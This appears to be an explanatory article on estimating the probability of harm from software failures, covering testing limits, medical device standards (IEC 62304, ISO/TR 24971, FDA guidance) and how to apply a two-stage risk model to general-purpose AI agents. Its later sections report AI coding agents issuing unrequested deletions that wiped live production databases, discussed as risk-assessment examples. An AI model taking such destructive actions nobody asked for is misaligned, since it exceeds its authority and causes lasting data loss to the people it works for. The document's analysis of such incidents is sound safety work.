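In a later analysis, AECL assigned every kind of software failure the same rate of 1 in 10,000 hours, based on the software's past performance. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to assuming that every part of a car fails equally often. The analysis was still more useful than the first one because AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection could not provide much confidence in beam scanning and energy selection, so AECL added interlocks for these functions that did not depend on the computer.

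### What other evidence can add

Most safety targets are less strict than one failure in a billion hours. A participant in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), a mailing list discussion among safety engineers, gives the example of one failure per 1,000 hours, which takes about 200 days to demonstrate. The participant also notes that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems. According to Littlewood and Strigini, under guidelines for that industry, nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands.

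Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having proposed a general limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though other writers often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. As the number of tests grows, however, the main doubt becomes whether the tests themselves are sound. A million simulated demands prove little if the simulator is unrealistic or the program that checks the answers misses some failures.

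Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of demands required. If experience with very similar programs is worth 2,000 clean demands, the simplest Bayesian calculation gives about 2,600 further demands for the reactor software instead of 4,600. But it is hard to decide what the experience is worth, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A good record with a development method is also limited evidence. If all ten projects that used a method met their reliability targets, an assessor with no other information should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the next will fall short.

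Another approach is to estimate the chance that a program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults, because its purpose is to avoid and remove them, but that it does not directly support any particular failure rate. The distinction matters for products with long lives. A program with a 90% chance of having no faults has at most a 10% chance of ever failing, while a program that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands will almost certainly fail within 10,000 demands.

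Testing can raise the estimated chance of perfection, but only if a faulty program would probably have failed the test. Suppose an assessor starts with an estimate of 50%, and a faulty program would have had a 10% chance of passing. After a pass, the chance of perfection rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. But a program with a fault that surfaces once in 5,000 years would pass a year of testing 99.98% of the time, so a pass would leave the 50% estimate almost unchanged.

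Mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can find such faults without waiting for them to cause a failure, and Daniels and Tudor recommend it. But the specification can still be wrong. When an Airbus A320 overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993, one factor was that the software, as its requirements specified, delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight.

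### Bishop's argument from accident rates

*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) starts by comparing the failure rate that tests can establish with the actual rate of aircraft accidents. If tests can show only that each critical system has less than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, then with 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that bound would allow 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40 a year, from all causes.

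This is partly because most dangerous software failures do not cause accidents. Bishop multiplies the rate of dangerous failures by the chance that one leads to an accident, which is the same calculation as P1 × P2. Backup systems and pilots could plausibly reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000. The bound would then be one accident in 10 million hours, still 100 times the target rate for aviation.

Bishop's main addition is that developers fix software after it fails. If each failure gives them a 1 in 10 chance of finding and repairing the fault, they will need 10 failures on average. With one dangerous fault in the software and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each time, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is:

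1 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01

This result does not depend on how often the fault appears, as long as the airlines ground the fleet during each attempted repair. If the aircraft keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the figure rises to 0.021.

Bishop converts this to 1.3 accidents per billion hours by dividing by 16 million hours of use, but that total appears to be twice what it should be. The example assumes sales of 10 units a month for five years, with each unit running 60% of the time. That gives about 7.9 million hours, so the rate should be about 2.7 per billion hours, which is still far lower than testing alone could support.

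The model is weakest in assuming a single dangerous fault, because the expected number of accidents rises in proportion to the number of faults, which nobody knows in advance. It also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept this kind of argument, and that early users might face a higher risk than later ones. The low accident rate shows that aviation software performs far better than the test bound, but that evidence came from years of flying, and the maker of a new kind of product has no such record. Daniels and Tudor similarly note that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to meet its requirements.

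### What the objection rules out

In the two-stage calculation, feasible testing cannot justify a P1 of one in a billion hours for complex new software. Bug counts and compliance with a development standard cannot supply the missing evidence, and a failure rate measured under one operational profile may not hold under another. The objection that software cannot have a failure probability at all is much weaker than the objection about testing, because that probability has a clear meaning once the assessor has specified the operational profile.

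An assessor can still use testing to put an upper bound on P1 of around 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 demands, if the test is realistic and detects every failure. When failures are common enough to count, as some failures of language models are, the assessor can estimate their probability directly. Software that must be much safer than testing can show needs outside controls, such as the Therac-20's interlocks, or other evidence that few of its failures would hurt anyone. If there is no credible bound, a manufacturer can assume that the failure will happen, as some medical software guidance advises, and base the rest of the estimate on what would happen next.

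## What medical software standards do when the probability is unknown

In 2006 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, issued IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The IEC saw no agreed way to calculate the probability of a software failure with traditional statistics, so it told manufacturers to assume that the software would fail. The rule, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, applied whenever a hazard could result from software departing from its specification: "the probability of such a malfunction shall be assumed to be 100%".

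### What the 100 percent rule fixes

The rule sets the probability of only one event, the software failure. P1 is the probability of the whole chain of events that ends with someone exposed to a hazard, and a person or a piece of equipment may interrupt that chain after the software fails. In Johner's example, a program displays the wrong medication. The patient enters a hazardous situation only when they take the drug, and a nurse may notice the mistake first.

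Suppose staff catch nine wrong entries out of ten, and one in 100 patients who take the wrong drug has a severe allergic reaction. Then:

P1 = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

P = P1 × P2 = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Assuming that the software will fail makes P1 equal to 1 only if nothing could stop the failure from affecting the patient. An example is an unattended infusion pump that delivers whatever dose its program calculates.

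The quoted sentence also gives no unit for the probability, such as per use or per lifetime. Many programs will almost certainly fail at some point, but nobody would sell one that failed on every use. If a copy fails once in the 10,000 times a hospital runs it before replacing it, a manufacturer that reads the rule as 100% per use overstates the risk from that program by a factor of 10,000.

### Johner's objection and the 2015 amendment

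The Johner Institute's main complaint concerns software sold on its own, such as a prescribing program that runs on an ordinary computer, because no surrounding hardware could block the effects of a failure. With the probability of failure set at 100%, Johner puts the probability of harm between 1% and just under 100%, depending on the context, and expects the resulting risk to be unacceptable in most cases. Even the 0.001 in the example above counts as "frequent" on the five-level grid in ISO/TR 24971. Rewriting the program to fail less often would not lower the estimated probability of harm, because the estimate assumes that the failure always occurs.

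The standard's writers probably did not want this result. Johner quotes Georg Heidenreich of the German standards committee for medicine, who followed the discussions and recalls that the assumption was meant only for sorting software into safety classes, not for manufacturers to decide whether a risk was acceptable. Johner agrees about the intention but thinks the wording invited the other reading, and reports that some auditors still insist on that reading.

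Johner gives manufacturers arguments to use against those auditors. One is that a single test with the right output refutes the 100% figure. This misses the purpose of the rule, which was a cautious convention for an unknown probability. No one believed that the software failed every time. Johner's comparison with human error is more persuasive. The chance that a nurse presses the wrong button is also hard to estimate, but no one asks manufacturers to assume that it happens every time.

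A 2015 amendment kept the requirement that manufacturers assume a failure probability of 1, but limited it to determining the safety class. Elsewhere in the risk analysis, a manufacturer can now use a lower estimate if it has one.

Johner thinks a manufacturer can assume at most 1 failure in 100 for each use case, even for new software, if it follows IEC 62304 and IEC 61508 and its tests run close to 100% of the relevant code. For software with a good record in use, the figure should be at least ten times lower. In the medication example, 1 in 100 would cut the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, two levels down the grid.

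The basis for the estimate is weak because Johner did not derive it from measured failure rates. The article lists some numbers from the literature, but most are counts of defects per 1,000 lines of code, which don't convert into failure rates. In the article's own example, Windows XP supposedly had more than a million defects, yet ran for an average of 300 hours between failures. Johner also cautions that such data do not prove that a given product has reached a given level.

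Still, 1 in 100 is a modest claim, and a manufacturer can check it. By the testing bound for failure-free demands, 459 realistic test uses without a failure would support it with 99% confidence. A manufacturer able to run this test has little reason to rely on Johner's number.

### Setting the unknown stage to 1

The 100% rule is a special case of a method that ISO/TR 24971 offers for any product. It says the probability of a systematic fault is hard to estimate because measuring how often such faults occur takes a lot of work and extensive data, and because experts have not agreed on a method for calculating it. It advises spending less effort on the estimate and more on preventing the faults.

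Software failure is one of four examples it lists of probabilities that are difficult to estimate:

- software failure
- sabotage of a device, or tampering with it
- new hazards that scientists poorly understand, such as the agent of mad cow disease, whose infectivity they know only imprecisely
- some toxic substances, including certain carcinogens, for which there may be no exposure low enough to be harmless

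The probability is unknown for different reasons in these cases. Researchers could eventually measure how infectious the agent of mad cow disease is, but they could not learn from laboratory work how often someone will decide to sabotage a ventilator.

A manufacturer that is unsure of a probability can first try to estimate a broad range for it or show that it is no higher than some value. If the manufacturer can estimate only P1 or only P2, it can set the other to 1, which makes their product an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guidance recommends this when the known probability is so low that the risk is negligible anyway, or so high that the risk clearly needs reducing.

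Suppose a manufacturer cannot estimate P1 for a software failure but has good clinical evidence on P2. If P2 is 1 in 10 million, harm is improbable even if the hazardous situation arises on every use, and the manufacturer can stop there. If P2 is one half, the probability of harm could be as high as one half, so the manufacturer should add a safeguard. The true probability might be tiny, but the manufacturer has no evidence to show that.

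The method is least informative for intermediate values of P2. If P2 is 1 in 1,000, the ceiling on the probability of harm is also 1 in 1,000, which is rated "frequent". If the hazardous situation arises in only 1 of 10,000 uses, the true probability is 1 in 10 million, which is "improbable", four levels lower. Two products with the same P2 would get the same rating even if one was thousands of times safer.

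### Judging by severity and blocking the path to harm

Under ISO/TR 24971, a manufacturer that cannot estimate the probability of harm at all should evaluate the risk by severity alone. The manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk can cover such cases in advance, for example by requiring a safeguard against any software failure that could kill.

Severity-only evaluation has the same drawback that Elahi found in worst-case analysis. An assessor who ignores probability completely will rate nearly every failure as catastrophic. To avoid this, the assessor has to exclude far-fetched outcomes, which requires a judgment about probability. That judgment is much rougher than estimating a rate, however, and people can often make it without failure data.

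Once the manufacturer has rated the severity, it should try to prevent the hazardous situation or keep it from leading to harm. If it can do neither, it should make the harm less severe. The guidance gives an example of each approach. An automatic cut-off can prevent the hazardous situation, which lowers P1. An alarm that brings a nurse in time lowers P2. Running a device on less than 42 volts makes any electric shock milder without changing how often shocks happen.

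A control outside the software can let a manufacturer estimate how often patients are exposed to a hazard without knowing how often the software fails. ISO/TR 24971 describes a ventilator whose software could fail and put too much pressure on a patient's airway. One possible safeguard is an over-pressure valve. Suppose tests show that the valve fails to open 1 in 10,000 times when it should. Even if the software fails on every use, the patient is exposed to the excess pressure only 1 time in 10,000. This estimate depends on a mechanical part that the manufacturer can test repeatedly, rather than on the software.

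This works only if the valve does not rely on the software and its failures are mostly random. Hardware can have design mistakes too. The guidance includes an example of a systematic fault in which a fuse fails to prevent a hazardous situation because a designer specified the wrong rating. Every device with that fuse would lack protection, and counting worn-out fuses would not reveal the mistake.

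### Safety classes and process rigor

Controls outside the device cannot cover every failure, so the guidance also calls for process rigor, meaning more demanding steps in design, development, manufacturing and maintenance. The rigor a product needs depends on how severe a fault's consequences would be and how well outside controls would contain them.

IEC 62304 puts a similar idea into practice with three safety classes. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy for drug and device companies, summarizes them:

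- Class A: a failure can cause no injury, or leaves only a minimal, acceptable risk
- Class B: a failure can cause an injury that is not serious
- Class C: a failure can cause serious injury or death

The manufacturer assumes that the software fails and asks how badly someone could be hurt. The severity of the possible injury determines the work required. For example, only class C software requires a documented detailed design, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

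Safeguards inside the software do not lower its class, because the faulty program might disable them. The Johner Institute notes that a manufacturer needs a control outside the software to lower the class. For example, a breathing aid might be made for patients who are awake and can breathe unaided. If it stops, they take off the mask, but if the program raises the pressure too far, it could injure a lung, so the software is in class C. If the manufacturer adds a mechanical valve that opens before the pressure can cause more than a brief, minor injury, the unchanged software moves to class B.

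The same valve would not be enough on an intensive care ventilator, because the software could still kill a patient by failing to deliver breaths, which releasing pressure doesn't prevent. The class depends on the worst harm the software could still cause with the outside controls in place, so if those controls leave even one way for it to cause serious harm, the software stays in class C.

The decision tree in the amended standard classifies software partly by whether a software failure results in unacceptable risk, and this wording has caused confusion. Johner calls it almost absurd, because all software would end up in class A if manufacturers took the question literally. Manufacturers are not supposed to sell a product whose risk they consider unacceptable, so they would always answer no. The question makes more sense if it refers to the risk before the manufacturer has improved the software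 itself.

### The FDA's software guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar position through different reasoning in *Content of Premarket Submissions for Software Contained in Medical Devices* (2005). The guidance defines risk as the product of severity and probability but makes an exception for software. The FDA reasoned that traditional statistics cannot determine the probability of software failures because they are systematic. It therefore recommended that manufacturers assume the failure will occur and estimate the risk from the severity of the result.

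The FDA's 2005 guidance sorted devices into three Levels of Concern: Major if a failure could cause death or serious injury, Moderate if it could cause minor injury, and Minor if it was unlikely to injure anyone. Indirect harm also counted, such as harm from a program giving a doctor wrong or late information. The level determined how much paperwork a manufacturer sent to the FDA. For a Major or Moderate device, this included a list of unfixed bugs, with an explanation of how each might affect safety.

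In 2023 the FDA replaced the three levels with two. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* calls for Enhanced Documentation if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a "probable" risk of death or serious injury, and Basic Documentation otherwise. According to a footnote, "probable" is meant to exclude purely hypothetical risks, so the threshold is much lower than the word would suggest in everyday English.

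In a webinar on the new guidance, FDA staff said that an infrared forehead thermometer needs Basic Documentation, because a wrong reading would probably not lead to death or serious injury. A continuous ventilator needs Enhanced Documentation, because badly timed breaths could kill or seriously injure a patient. The draft guidance had five such examples, and the final version had 27 after manufacturers asked for more. Manufacturers evidently found it hard to tell which level applied, even though they didn't have to calculate a failure rate.

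The FDA and the IEC treat outside controls differently. Under both the 2005 and the 2023 FDA guidance, a manufacturer chooses the FDA level as though it had not yet added any safeguards, so the valve that moves the breathing aid from class C to class B under IEC 62304 would leave it at Enhanced. The difference makes sense because the two ratings have different purposes. The IEC class determines how the manufacturer builds the software, which the 2023 guidance does not cover. The FDA level determines how much evidence the agency's reviewers see, and they need to see the evidence that the safeguards work. The 2023 guidance was still in force in August 2026.

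### Exploitability in place of likelihood

The operational profile from normal use is a poor guide to how often a failure will happen under deliberate attack. A fault that only one input in a billion triggers will rarely matter in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows about it can supply that input every time.

For this reason, the FDA's cybersecurity guidance replaces likelihood with exploitability, which is how easily an attacker could take advantage of a weakness. Its 2016 guidance on devices already on sale combines exploitability with the severity of harm to patients. In that guidance, the FDA accepts setting an unknown probability to 1 but suggests using a scoring tool instead. One such tool, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, bases its score partly on whether the attacker needs physical access to the device, a password, or a mistake by a user. The FDA also relies on exploitability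 in its 2023 guidance on new devices, because it believes neither past data nor modeling can give the likelihood of an attack. According to IntuitionLabs, the agency has since reissued that guidance, most recently in February 2026.

Unlike setting every probability to 1, scoring exploitability lets a manufacturer decide what to repair first. An infusion pump that anyone on the internet can reprogram needs repair sooner than one that an attacker would have to open with a screwdriver. But an exploitability score is not a probability and can't replace P1 in the two-stage calculation, because a weakness that is easy to exploit may never attract an attacker.

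### The second edition of IEC 62304

A second edition of IEC 62304 is in preparation. Published claims about its progress conflict, but as of late 2026 it is still at the committee draft stage, which is normally followed by a committee draft for voting, a final draft and publication. The published standard is therefore still the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment.

The best evidence of the new edition's progress comes from national standards bodies and people close to the committee. ISS's *Health software*, a project record from Serbia's standards institute, shows that the working draft was approved for the next stage in April 2025, and gives 29 May 2026 as the date for a committee draft. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group had dealt with almost 1,500 comments on a first committee draft and planned to issue a second within weeks. Johner expected no final draft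 before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029, a little later than the IEC's forecast of October 2028. BSI's *Medical device software*, the British standards body's project page, still listed the edition as a proposal in November 2026.

The software company Critical Software gives a much earlier timetable, saying that the final draft stage began in May 2026 and that publication will follow in early to mid 2027. The Serbian record makes this very unlikely, since it dates the committee draft, a much earlier stage, to the end of that same month. In another article, *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, the company announced publication for 12 August 2026, which did not happen.

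The IEC withdrew an earlier attempt at a second edition around the end of 2021. According to a speaker in Jama Software's *[Webinar Recap] IEC 62304 Edition 2*, that attempt produced the design specification for the current attempt, and the project team is reluctant to depart from it in case the work stops again.

The draft replaces the three safety classes with two levels of process rigor. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, by Kaestner and Furlong, describes two grounds for claiming Level I: the software is very unlikely to contribute to harm, or the harm is negligible. Christian Kaestner is on the team writing the standard but was giving a personal view, and the wording may change. IntuitionLabs describes a stricter test in the design specification, under which Level I software cannot contribute to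 a hazardous situation at all.

Kaestner also describes a change to the 100 percent rule. Manufacturers would assume that the software certainly contains defects, but could assign a lower probability to those defects causing failures if they can justify it. If they can't quantify that probability, they would use the highest probability level. Kaestner's slides call this probability P1, although P1 in ISO/TR 24971 also includes everything that happens between the failure and the exposure.

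This would be a considerable shift, because since 2006 manufacturers have not been able to reduce their development work by arguing that their software rarely fails. Under the draft as Kaestner describes it, a good enough argument might be sufficient, depending largely on what counts as a justification. The committee is putting a lot of effort into an annex on the meaning of "worst case", "unlikely" and "negligible harm".

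| Scheme | Levels | How likelihood enters | Do outside controls lower the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 with 2015 amendment | A, B, C | Assume the software fails | Yes |
| IEC 62304, second edition draft | I, II | Assume defects, but failures can be rated less likely if justified | Yes |
| FDA, 2005 | Minor, Moderate, Major | Assume the software fails | No |
| FDA, 2023 | Basic, Enhanced | Ignore purely hypothetical risks | No |

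### Whether more rigor means fewer failures

Safety classes make sense only if a more rigorous process produces software that fails less often. ISO/TR 24971 states that manufacturers can presume that more rigor makes some systematic faults less likely to enter a product or go unnoticed. This is plausible, since a second engineer who reads the code will find some mistakes that the first one missed, but the size of the effect is harder to determine.

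Defect counts are weak evidence for the value of rigorous development. Among the figures the Johner Institute collected, a safety-critical system had 24.4 defects per 1,000 lines of code (1.4 critical and 23 non-critical). The usual assumption for commercial software such as Windows XP is 30. The comparison is unfair, however, because engineers probably searched the safety-critical system more thoroughly.

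The evidence is better for one part of a rigorous process, testing more of the code. Johner cites a study by Gopinath and colleagues of hundreds of open-source projects. The researchers compared how much of each program its tests ran with how many deliberately inserted errors the tests caught. From their results, Johner estimates that tests covering 80% of a program's statements would find about 70% of its defects. The study covered only Java projects, and inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The program could still fail frequently if the missed 30% included the faults that users trigger most often.

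Recall data suggest that rigor matters both before and after a product goes on sale. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In its 2005 guidance, the FDA said it believed that most software problems in the field affected devices whose software had changed since the agency's review. This supports careful control of updates, but it does not show that manufacturers with stricter procedures had fewer recalls, because the figures do not group manufacturers by strictness.

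A more recent study does compare devices, but by their clinical validation. According to IntuitionLabs, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices in a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*. Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published evidence that they worked on patients or patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Among the recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing patient data and 2.0 for those validated in new studies, which are usually more demanding. Validated devices therefore had fewer recalls, but the more demanding kind of validation was not associated with a further reduction. Companies that validate their products may also be more careful in other ways, and IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the finished device.

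The safety record of airliners whose software followed DO-178B fits the presumption too, but those aircraft also had backup systems and trained pilots. A manufacturer could not use any of this evidence to convert a safety class into a failure rate.

Comparing recalls across the safety classes would not show whether stricter processes prevent failures either. Manufacturers use the strictest processes on the software that can do the most harm, and failures in that software are the most likely to lead to a recall. Class C software could therefore have more recalls than class A software even if the extra work prevented most of its failures. A fair test would need similar programs, built with different levels of rigor and used in the same way for long enough to count their failures.

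## Where to draw the line between the two stages for a general-purpose model

The maker of an infusion pump can settle most of the questions behind P1 and P2 by stating what the pump is for. If it is for giving painkillers to adults in hospital, a wrong dose is a failure, one infusion is the natural unit to count in, and the first stage ends when the wrong dose reaches a patient. A general-purpose model has no such stated purpose, so an assessor has to decide what counts as misbehavior, which unit to count in and where the first stage ends. Two assessors who decide differently can report very different probabilities for the same model.

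### Intended use and language models

Medical guidance offers little help in deciding where to draw the line for a general-purpose model. ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, its guidance for medical devices that use machine learning, on 17 June 2026, according to the ISS record. ISO's summary states that the guidance does not apply to such devices if they use large language models or generative AI.

*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organization NSF, calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky". Language models fit the guidance's own definition of a machine learning model, and some devices are hard to place, such as one whose language model is limited to a fixed list of labels. But NSF points out that the guidance assumes a limited range of outputs and a right answer to check them against.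 A tumor detector meets both conditions, because it reports a tumor or no tumor and a biopsy can check the result. A model that writes a free-text report on an X-ray does not, so the exclusion reflects a real difference even if the boundary is blurred.

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) uses an imaginary lung cancer tool to show the difficulty. The manufacturer intends the tool for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer. A family doctor uploads a patient's notes and chest X-ray and asks for a diagnosis. Another doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers that too, although the manufacturer never tested it for abscesses.

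Under ISO 14971, the intended use is whatever the maker has in mind, so a doctor's question can't change it. The abscess question is therefore better described as foreseeable misuse than as a new intended use, which is how Onitiu and colleagues describe such prompts. Doctors might type the same questions under either description, and the manufacturer still has to consider how often the tool would answer each kind wrongly.

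Their example also shows why misbehavior can be hard to recognize. The model invents symptoms that are not in the patient's notes and suggests empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. The invented symptoms are real signs of lung disease, so the answer seems medically sound. Onitiu and colleagues argue that the border between working and malfunctioning is much less clear for a general-purpose model than for software with one task.

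Onitiu and colleagues propose "backward-walking" as a remedy. The manufacturer first explores what the model can do, then works back to the questions, wordings and clinical situations for which it can show the tool is safe. This could give an open-ended product a usable statement of purpose. However, the method covers only models that a company has adapted for medicine, and it depends on the original developer supplying enough documentation. They did not try it on a real device.

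### Stating an operating domain first

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes a more general solution, which is to define an operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving and means a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that can drive itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its domain has to specify the roads and the weather. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess it without a similar description. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

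Khlaaf's domain has five parts: the application, the people involved, the components and interfaces through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. The assessor goes through combinations of these and asks what could go wrong. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. It may classify a cancer on darker skin as harmless.

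Estimating a probability of failure requires an operational profile, which covers the conditions a model will face and how common each one is. A stated domain lists the conditions but not their frequencies. Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood as out of scope and calls for a separate assessment of each application. That is manageable for a company building one product on a model, but not for a developer whose customers build thousands. People can also use a model outside its stated domain. A carmaker can program a car not to drive itself on unsuitable roads, but a general-purpose model will usually attempt whatever someone types unless the product around it blocks the request.

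### What counts as misbehavior

Suppose a company lets an AI agent fix bugs and update records in its live customer database. The misbehavior is a destructive action that nobody asked for, and the harm is lasting loss of customer data. "Destructive" can cover both deleting and overwriting data. "Nobody asked for" is harder to define, because several people may have given the agent instructions.

The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks the instructions a model receives. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, and the instructions of the company that builds a product outrank those of its users. If that company has told its agent never to delete records without a manager's approval, an engineer using the agent can't waive the rule, and the agent misbehaves if it deletes records at the engineer's request without that approval. In a product without the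 rule, the same deletion would be acceptable, so an assessor can't count misbehavior from a log of commands without knowing which instructions applied.

Requests can also be ambiguous. In an example from OpenAI, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, which is almost certainly not what the user meant. For the database agent, an assessor could treat a deletion as requested only if someone named the data or the task could not be done without deleting it. Some cases would remain doubtful, and two people could grade the same sample to see how many.

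Other requirements are too vague for violations to be counted. OpenAI wants its assistant to "take extra care" with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file, but a log does not show how much care an agent took. OpenAI's stated goals don't work as a test either. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue independently, so a model does not misbehave by failing to benefit humanity on a given day.

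The agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about that incident because some of the details came from the chatbot. It is safer to judge the database agent by the commands it issued. A destructive command counts as misbehavior even if the database rejects it, but proposing a deletion and waiting for approval does not.

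### Replies, tasks, users or years

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk, much as ISO 14971 does, as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity ...". The definition doesn't specify the amount of use that the probability covers, such as a single reply or a year of use.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses a forecast of a 40% chance of rain to show why it matters what a probability measures. The forecast may mean that rain fell on 40% of similar days, or that rain will fall for 40% of the day, in which case a dry day is very unlikely. Similarly, the chance that an AI system causes harm in one interaction may be tiny, while the chance that it causes harm at least once during the year is high.

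If each interaction has the same probability p of causing harm, and the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n interactions is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one chatbot reply in a million causes harm, and a typical user receives 10 replies a day. The chance of harm per reply is "remote" on the five-level grid in ISO/TR 24971. Over a year, the user receives 3,650 replies and has about a 1 in 275 chance of being harmed at least once, which is "frequent" on the same grid. A service with a million such users should expect about 3,650 harmful replies a year. If harmful replies are concentrated among a few vulnerable people, the expected total stays the same but fewer users suffer harm.

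Some harms have no sensible probability per reply. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. No single post causes the harm, so the assessor has to use a longer unit, such as a year of one person's use.

The choice of where to draw the line has legal consequences because the AI Act leaves much of the assessment to companies. A provider whose system falls in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation suits them. A company could also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Requiring companies to report an upper bound on the probability would remove the incentive to collect little data, because smaller samples give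 higher bounds.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This makes sense because a customer deciding whether to use a product and a regulator responsible for a whole country need different figures. The limit for acceptable risk has to use the same unit as the estimate.

For the database agent, a task is the most practical unit. One task may involve hundreds of commands, and a single mistake may lead to several destructive ones, so counting each command would exaggerate the number of separate problems. The first probability is the share of tasks with at least one unrequested destructive action. The second is the share of those tasks that end in lasting loss.

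### Output or exposure

The first stage could end at the model's output, when the agent issues a destructive command, or at exposure, when a deletion takes effect on live data. Exposure corresponds to what ISO 14971 calls a hazardous situation. The table shows how the two options differ for single tasks.

| What happens during the task | Misbehavior | Hazardous situation | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
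| The agent issues an unrequested deletion, and the database refuses it | Yes | No | No |
| An unrequested deletion wipes a test copy | Yes | No | No |
| An unrequested deletion wipes live data, and backups restore all of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unrequested deletion wipes live data, and some of it is gone for good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An authorized employee asks for a deletion by mistake, and no backup exists | No | Yes | Yes |

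PocketOS belongs in the third row because Railway recovered the data. The 30-hour outage was a separate harm and needs its own second-stage estimate. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes a later and worse case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it. Backups restored only part of the data. If the missing part included customer data, the case belongs in the fourth row.

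With M for misbehavior and E for exposure of the live data, the chance of loss through misbehavior has three factors:

P(loss through misbehavior) = P(M) × P(E | M) × P(loss | M and E)

Drawing the line at the output keeps P(M) separate and combines the other two probabilities, while drawing it at exposure combines the first two. As in the exposed wire example, the product is the same either way if both estimates use the same line. But the choice changes which stage a safeguard belongs to. Limiting the agent's permissions lowers P(E | M), which is part of the second stage if the line is at the output and part of the first if it is at exposure.

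Drawing the line at the model's output usually suits a general-purpose model better because the developer and the customer have different evidence. The developer does not know how each customer stores its backups, and a single customer has seen too few tasks to measure rare misbehavior. Both kinds of evidence mattered at PocketOS. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

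Even with the line drawn at the model's output, P(M) depends on the setup as well as the model. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume after running into mismatched credentials, and it might never have tried in a setup without that obstacle. The developer's tests therefore need to include the obstacles that customers' agents meet.

An advantage of the exposure cut is that it includes losses that an estimate starting from misbehavior leaves out. P1 in the medical sense covers every way of reaching the hazardous situation, including the employee's mistaken request in the last row of the table.

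### Harm without misbehavior

A system can do exactly what its designers required and still hurt someone. In Khlaaf's example from automated driving, one requirement is that the car moves into the right lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, speed up or swerve too sharply. Without the safety requirement, a car could cut in front of a cyclist to reach its lane and still meet its specification. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for treating a system that meets its intent as safe.

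Malicious users create the same problem for language models. OpenAI lists "harmful instructions" as a category of risk, in which the assistant causes harm by following orders. Some of these cases are misbehavior under the definition used here, because OpenAI requires its models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a biological weapon. But a fraudster may ask for a letter telling a customer that a supplier's bank details have changed. Honest companies send such letters too, so a model that writes one for a fraudster may have broken no requirement. In the database example, a departing employee who still has full authority could ask the agent to delete customer records, and the request might look like routine maintenance.

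The full formula for the probability of harm therefore has two terms:

P(harm) = P(M) P(harm | M) + P(not M) P(harm | not M)

The first term is the two-stage product, and the second covers tasks in which the model behaved as required. In both terms, "harm" should mean harm that the agent's actions helped to cause. Otherwise, a disk that happened to fail while the agent was working correctly would count toward the second term.

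The second term is larger than the first when:

P(harm | not M) / P(harm | M) > P(M) / P(not M)

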